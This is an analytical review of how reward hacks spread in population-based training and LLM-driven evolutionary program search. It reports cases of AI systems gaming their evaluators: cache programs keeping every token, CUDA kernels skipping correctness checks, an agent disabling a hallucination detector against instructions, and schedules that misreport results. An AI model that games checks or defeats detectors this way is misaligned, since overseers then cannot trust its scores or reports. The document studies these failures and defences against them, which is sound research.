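A more informative test is to score the results with a classifier that played no part in selection. Jaderberg and colleagues selected image generators on a quality score from one classifier, and that score was 6.80, compared with 6.39 for the best independent training. The score from a second classifier, not used in selection, was 6.89, compared with 6.45. The two gains were nearly equal, so there is no sign that selection exploited a peculiarity of the first classifier. However, both scores use the same formula, so a weakness in the formula could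 have affected both.

### When selection favours the wrong trait

In one experiment, copying spread a trait that raised the selection score but harmed the final result. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, trained populations of 50 networks to classify photographs. They used current accuracy as the selection score and allowed only the learning rate to be adjusted. Lowering the learning rate immediately raises accuracy, but doing so too early limits what the network can eventually learn. Networks with lower rates won the early comparisons, and their settings spread.

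When Dalibard and Jaderberg trained new networks on the schedules the populations had found, average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. They then divided the population into groups and selected some of the groups by how quickly their networks improved in further training. The resulting schedules reached 76.5%.

The accuracy figures were correct, so this was not a hack of the checker. But the selection score was a poor proxy for final accuracy, and the population adapted to that score. Gradient descent couldn't change the learning rate, so the harmful trait must have spread through random changes and copying alone. The experiment therefore supports one part of the replicator model, in which copying favours whatever raises the current score. It doesn't show how fast a learned hack would spread, because gradient descent can also create hacks in members that haven't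 copied another network.

Population-based training can also tune the reward function. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) did this in *DexPBT* while training simulated robot arms to grasp and move objects. Ranking each member by its own reward would favour members whose settings gave more reward for the same behaviour. Petrenko and colleagues ranked members by a separate objective instead.

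They also designed the reward to prevent a common hack, in which a robot keeps collecting reward by staying near its target. The robot gets reward only when the hand or object moves closer than it has been before in that attempt. If the distance goes from 10 cm to 6, back to 8, and then to 5, the robot gets credit for 4 cm and then for 1 cm. Moving back and forth earns nothing extra, so this hack doesn't arise and can't spread through copying.

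Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, also removed an exploit before training. They were testing agents' memory, and knew from experience that agents in richer games could "cheat" by storing information in the environment, for example by walking along one side of a corridor as a reminder of which way to turn at the end. In one of their tasks, they prevented this by holding the agent still for 280 time steps between showing it the cue and letting it choose a direction. Their populations of nine therefore couldn't show whether this kind of cheating would have spread.

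Creus Castanyer and colleagues saw something close to reward hacking in the single model they used as a baseline for their population. The model wrote programming problems and solved them. Its success rate became nearly perfect because its problems became easier, and by step 100 some required little more than multiplying a number by three. In the population, where separate adapters wrote and solved the problems, a writer received a higher reward when its partner failed more often, but no reward if the partner never succeeded.

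The population's solvers had lower success rates during training than the single model but did better on outside tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the population averaged 27.0% and the single model 17.3%. On mathematics, the averages were 38.2% and 34.1%. This suggests that the single model's high training score partly reflected easy problems.

These results do not establish that populations resist reward hacking. Just one writer and one solver, with separate adapters, were enough to avoid the collapse into easy problems, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues consider this separation the main cause of the improvement. The population also received more training in total because they gave each of its eight adapters as much computation as the single model, whereas Xu and colleagues matched total computation.

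### How each system departs from the equation

All these systems used small populations and continued training between copies, so they break the replicator equation's assumptions of a very large population and no mutation. None copied members in proportion to their payoff advantage. The table also includes *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues, 2021), which chooses hyperparameters with a statistical model of which settings have worked so far, instead of changing them at random.

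| Study | What triggers copying | Other departures |
|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Low rank, or losing a comparison with a peer | None at the moment of copying |
| Stepleton and colleagues | A significantly lower score than a peer | Members copy weights but keep their own hyperparameters |
| Dalibard and Jaderberg | Low rank | Groups have different selection scores |
| Parker-Holder and colleagues | Low rank | Past results guide changes to hyperparameters |
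| Petrenko and colleagues | Low rank | Middle-ranked members also change hyperparameters |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Low rank | Some members have two parents, and payoffs depend on opponents |
| Xu and colleagues | Low rank and a large enough gap in scores | Past checkpoints can be donors, and hyperparameters can come from two members |

### The missing measurement

None of these seven studies tracked what share of the population was hacking, which is the main gap in the evidence. Population experiments show that copying spreads high-scoring weights, and single-run experiments show that gradient training can find and strengthen hacks. Without a record of hacking in each member over time, researchers can't measure how much copying adds to the spread of hacks beyond gradient training, or check whether the hack's share follows the curve the replicator equation predicts.

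*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) shows how to set up part of such an experiment, although it used single models. It trained models on their own correct answers after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as gibberish or the phrase "Thought process:". Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the 2,000 examples, and the amounts rotated across three runs. The researchers also measured how often each language-model judge accepted each kind as correct. To predict which kinds would spread in reinforcement learning, they combined this acceptance rate with how often the model produced each kind beforehand. These two quantities correspond to the payoff and the starting share in the replicator equation.

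A population experiment could plant a hack in one of eight learners and compare full copying, copying of hyperparameters only, and no copying. The uncorrected Enigmata puzzles would suit this experiment because the original arithmetic checker accepts forbidden operators and the corrected one rejects them. Running both checkers on the learners' answers would show how often each learner used the exploit. Given a record of which learner copied which, the Price equation could separate the spread due to copying from that due to training.

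Varying the hack's advantage would also show whether the hack spreads faster when its advantage is larger, as in the replicator equation, or whether its speed depends only on whether the advantage exceeds the copying threshold.

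## Recorded cases in evolutionary program search

Nobody has published a record of how a hack's share of a population of networks changed over time, but researchers who evolve computer programs routinely log most of the data needed for one. In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and high-scoring programs become parents, the starting points for further rewrites. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known example, and OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of it.

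In evolutionary program search, the variants are classes of programs, and the model's weights stay fixed. Exploits are easier to study in programs than in networks because anyone with the log can read the code, rerun it and trace its ancestors.

### How programs become parents

The rule for choosing parents determines how much a high score helps an exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score and 30% from the rest. Vesper keeps at most 25 programs, so about five of them produce most of the next rewrites.

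Other systems give weaker programs more protection. The version of OpenEvolve used in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides programs among islands, separate populations that occasionally exchange members. Each island sorts its programs into cells by length and by how unusual their code is. A new program replaces the one already in its cell only if it scores higher, so an exploit can replace a legitimate program in its own cell while those in other cells survive.

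The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that modify their own code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives its rule for choosing parents, in which an agent's probability of selection is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c).

Here s is the agent's score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An agent with a score of 1 and no children has a weight of 0.99, about twice that of a childless agent with a score of 0.5. After the first agent has one child, the two weights are about equal. An exploit can therefore spread widely only if the children inherit it and become parents themselves.

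### What the programs exploited

Poudel and colleagues evolved programs to shrink the cache in which a language model stores information about each token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. The programs had to discard more than 80% of the tokens while preserving the model's accuracy. In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 the model achieved with a full cache. Poudel and colleagues inspected the retained tokens and found that both programs had kept all of them. A rewrite had deleted the few characters of code that cut the list of tokens to the permitted length, and the evaluator didn't check the length. With those characters restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

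The same trick appeared in a separate run of 1,500 rewrites. By rewrite 1,073, the run had produced a program that scored 90.7 without the trick. By rewrite 1,264, a program from an unrelated island had taken first place with 95.6 by keeping every token.

These runs also roughly indicate how often the model invents the trick. If the trick appears in half of all runs with 500 rewrites, the chance per rewrite is about one in 700, and the trick would appear in nearly 90% of runs with 1,500 rewrites. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, and their settings differed, but they show why a count of hacks must allow for the same hack arising independently more than once.

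In February 2025, Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times from its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved programs for graphics processors. Outsiders could not reproduce them. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that they avoided the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

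*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment that aimed to stop the system's evolved agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent achieved a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It disabled the detector for these false claims by removing the markers the detector relied on, though it had been instructed not to change them. Another lineage reached a score of 1.67 without hacking. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible.

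Hacks are also common in AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments over three months. A separate AI agent checked each experiment's set-up for known loopholes before the search began, but users still often found that apparent progress was cheating. In one case, a user's system had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The study doesn't report how many experiments were affected.

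People found several of these exploits because the results looked too good. If the cache exploit had raised the score by two points instead of matching the full cache, people might have mistaken it for an ordinary improvement. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous hacks.

### Small edits and full rewrites

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three evolutionary systems to ten problems in computer systems research. They report that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make small edits within a marked region.

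Two of the examples come from full rewrites. In a task about placing AI models on graphics processors, a rewrite deleted the variable that set the memory limit. The program caught and ignored the resulting error, so it continued without any limit. In Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud providers cheaply, a rewrite failed to send some of the data and cut costs by 90%. If the model had been restricted to small edits, the relevant code could have been outside the region it was allowed to change.

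In the replicator–mutator equation, restricting edits lowers the rate at which honest programs turn into hacks but doesn't change the payoff of any hack that arises. It also excludes some useful changes, so Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety.

They give no hacking rates for the two methods, so the size of the difference is unknown. Keeping edits small doesn't prevent hacking by itself, since deleting a few characters was enough in the cache study. In the 1,500-rewrite run, the deleted characters were outside the marked region, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the boundary. In another task, Cheng and colleagues found a program that balanced the load on a set of processors by giving 97% of the components no weight. They fixed this by changing the evaluator to require at least one copy of every component.

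Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, let the model edit any part of the code but overrode the most exploitable parts during evaluation. Their programs competed to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed level of accuracy fastest. The evaluator supplied its own training data, test data and loss function, and it blocked changes that would give the network access to text it was supposed to predict. Replacing the loss function with an easier one would bring no payoff advantage, because the evaluator ignored the replacement, so selection would neither spread nor remove such a change.

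The best of about 900 programs trained the network in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the best existing program. Jin and colleagues don't report how many programs attempted the blocked exploits. They acknowledge that keeping the loss function fixed also rules out genuine improvements to it.

### How often exploits win, and whether they spread

Most of these reports describe incidents but omit the number of runs that had none. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report that number for five tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran each of three search methods 40 times on every task, with 200 rewrites per run, and checked whether the best program from each run had performed the task.

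| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

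The last two tasks are geometry problems whose evaluators verify the program's output, which suggests that evaluator quality matters a great deal. The choice of model may matter too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, none of 118 winning transaction schedules was an exploit. But an exploit rate of 3 in 120 would still produce none about 5% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

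Even a rare exploit can determine the reported result, because researchers usually keep only the highest-scoring program from many runs. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that outscores every legitimate program, the highest-scoring program from 40 runs is an exploit 64% of the time. In transaction scheduling, one search method appeared to do five times as well as sampling programs independently, but its advantage fell to 2% after Oved and colleagues removed the exploits.

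Their data also contain the best evidence that exploits spread within a search. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. The exploit won only three of the 120 runs, which contained 24,000 rewrites in total. This implies that the model invented it about once in 8,000 rewrites. At that rate, a run of 200 rewrites would produce 0.025 independent inventions on average, so nearly all 69 programs must have inherited the exploit from earlier ones.

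The model may have copied some exploits from programs other than the parent, because the prompt for each rewrite also includes part of the archive. Finding out which program an exploit came from would require comparing it with every program in its prompt.

### Removing hacks from the parent pool

Vesper tries to stop exploits from spreading by having a second AI agent inspect every program after evaluation. If the agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, the program cannot become a parent. Giving the program a score of zero would not guarantee this, because Vesper draws some parents from low-scoring programs.

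If the detector caught every hack, no hack would have offspring. Every hack would be a new mutation from a non-hacking parent, so the proportion of programs flagged would directly measure the mutation rate.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. They ran each configuration twice, with 40 million tokens per run. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the detector flagged 7.8% of programs when the agents couldn't consult a database of past attempts and 16.6% when they could. With the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, it flagged none. Two runs are too few to show that the database increased hacking, although the database could in principle pass on ideas from hacks the detector missed.

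The table shows the results for GPT-5.2-Codex. For searches without a detector, Ishibashi and colleagues found the best valid result by discarding scores above 3 after the search.

| Detector | Database | Programs per run | Highest score before filtering | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 338 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| No | No | 452 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| Yes | Yes | 568 | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
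| No | Yes | 742 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |

The detector kept absurd scores out of the results, but it did not improve the best valid score, even though Ishibashi and colleagues write that it did for this model. Reviewing programs used up tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. The detector may have failed to improve the best score partly because the stronger model could match AlphaEvolve's published result within about a tenth of the budget, before hacks had much time to displace valid programs. The detector might help more on a harder problem.

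As with the propagation factor R, a rare hack declines only if each hacking parent adds fewer than one hacking child to the parent pool on average. If each parent would add k such children without a detector, an imperfect detector must catch more than 1 − 1/k of them to make the hack decline, or more than 80% when k = 5.

This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely. A child usually inherits most of its parent's code, so a detector that overlooked the parent's exploit will probably overlook the child's too. Suppose there are ten types of exploit, and the detector always catches nine of them and always misses the other. If all ten arise equally often, it catches 90% of new hacks, but the missed type reproduces as if there were no detector, so selection favours it.

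The search also keeps producing new hacks. In runs without the database, the detector flagged an average of 26 programs per run. If it caught 90% of hacks, about three more per run would have entered the parent pool. None can have scored above the honest range, because the highest score stayed below 2.64. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many hacks the detector missed or how many honest programs it wrongly removed.

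Other researchers filter out hacks only after the search. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes Cloudcast programs that found the evaluator's functions and used them to compare candidate answers. Genuine solutions plateaued at about 0.01, while hacks typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This kept high-scoring hacks out of the final results, but they could still act as parents during the search.

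### Comparing the logs with the replicator equation

The transaction-scheduling run supports the equation's prediction that a variant with a higher score will spread even if it does nothing useful. It doesn't test the prediction that the log-odds of the hack's share rise in a straight line, because Oved and colleagues report how common the exploit was over the whole run but not how its share changed. In the cache study, an exploit took first place, but the study doesn't report what fraction of programs used it.

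Researchers couldn't calculate these shares from ancestry alone, because a rewrite can remove a program's exploit, improve it or add another. They would have to classify every program by its behaviour, which means running the program again for three of the four exploits that Oved and colleagues found. That team recommends recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completed. Combined with each program's parent and time of creation, this record would show when the exploit arose, how fast it spread and how often rewrites removed it.

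Even complete logs from program search would not be enough to determine how fast a hack spreads through population-based training, where gradient updates also change the hack's share of the population. In program search, the model that writes the exploits does not change during the search, so deleting the programs also deletes the exploit.
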